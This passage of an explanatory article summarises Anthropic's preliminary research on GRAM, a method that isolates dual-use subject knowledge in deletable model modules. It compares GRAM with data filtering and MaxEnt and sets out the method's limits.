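The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on web text, computer code and scientific papers. The models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module again had about the same effect as filtering, both before and after fine-tuning. So did a simpler approach that trains a filtered model first and then adds a small set of weights for each subject. By contrast, fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt.

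GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. The filtered models treated the unlabelled text as general and learned the subjects from it, so their ratio on removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialized in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. However, they removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those in an unusual style.

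The results for larger models are promising but easy to overstate. The researchers tested seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with only one training run at each of the two largest. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. The ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, but it compares each model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with size, partly because the test used the same amount of fine-tuning text at every size, although the larger unfiltered models were trained on more text.

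Switching a module off only suppresses knowledge of the subject if the module stays in the file. Turning the module's output back up from zero restored performance on the subject to the level of the unfiltered model. The comparison with filtering therefore applies only to a copy from which the developer has deleted the module.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the results preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure that it ever will. The researchers also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured only how well the models predict text, so they have not tested whether GRAM still matches filtering when models must answer new questions, draw inferences or solve problems. Some subjects may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method,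 including filtering the training data, to separate them cleanly.
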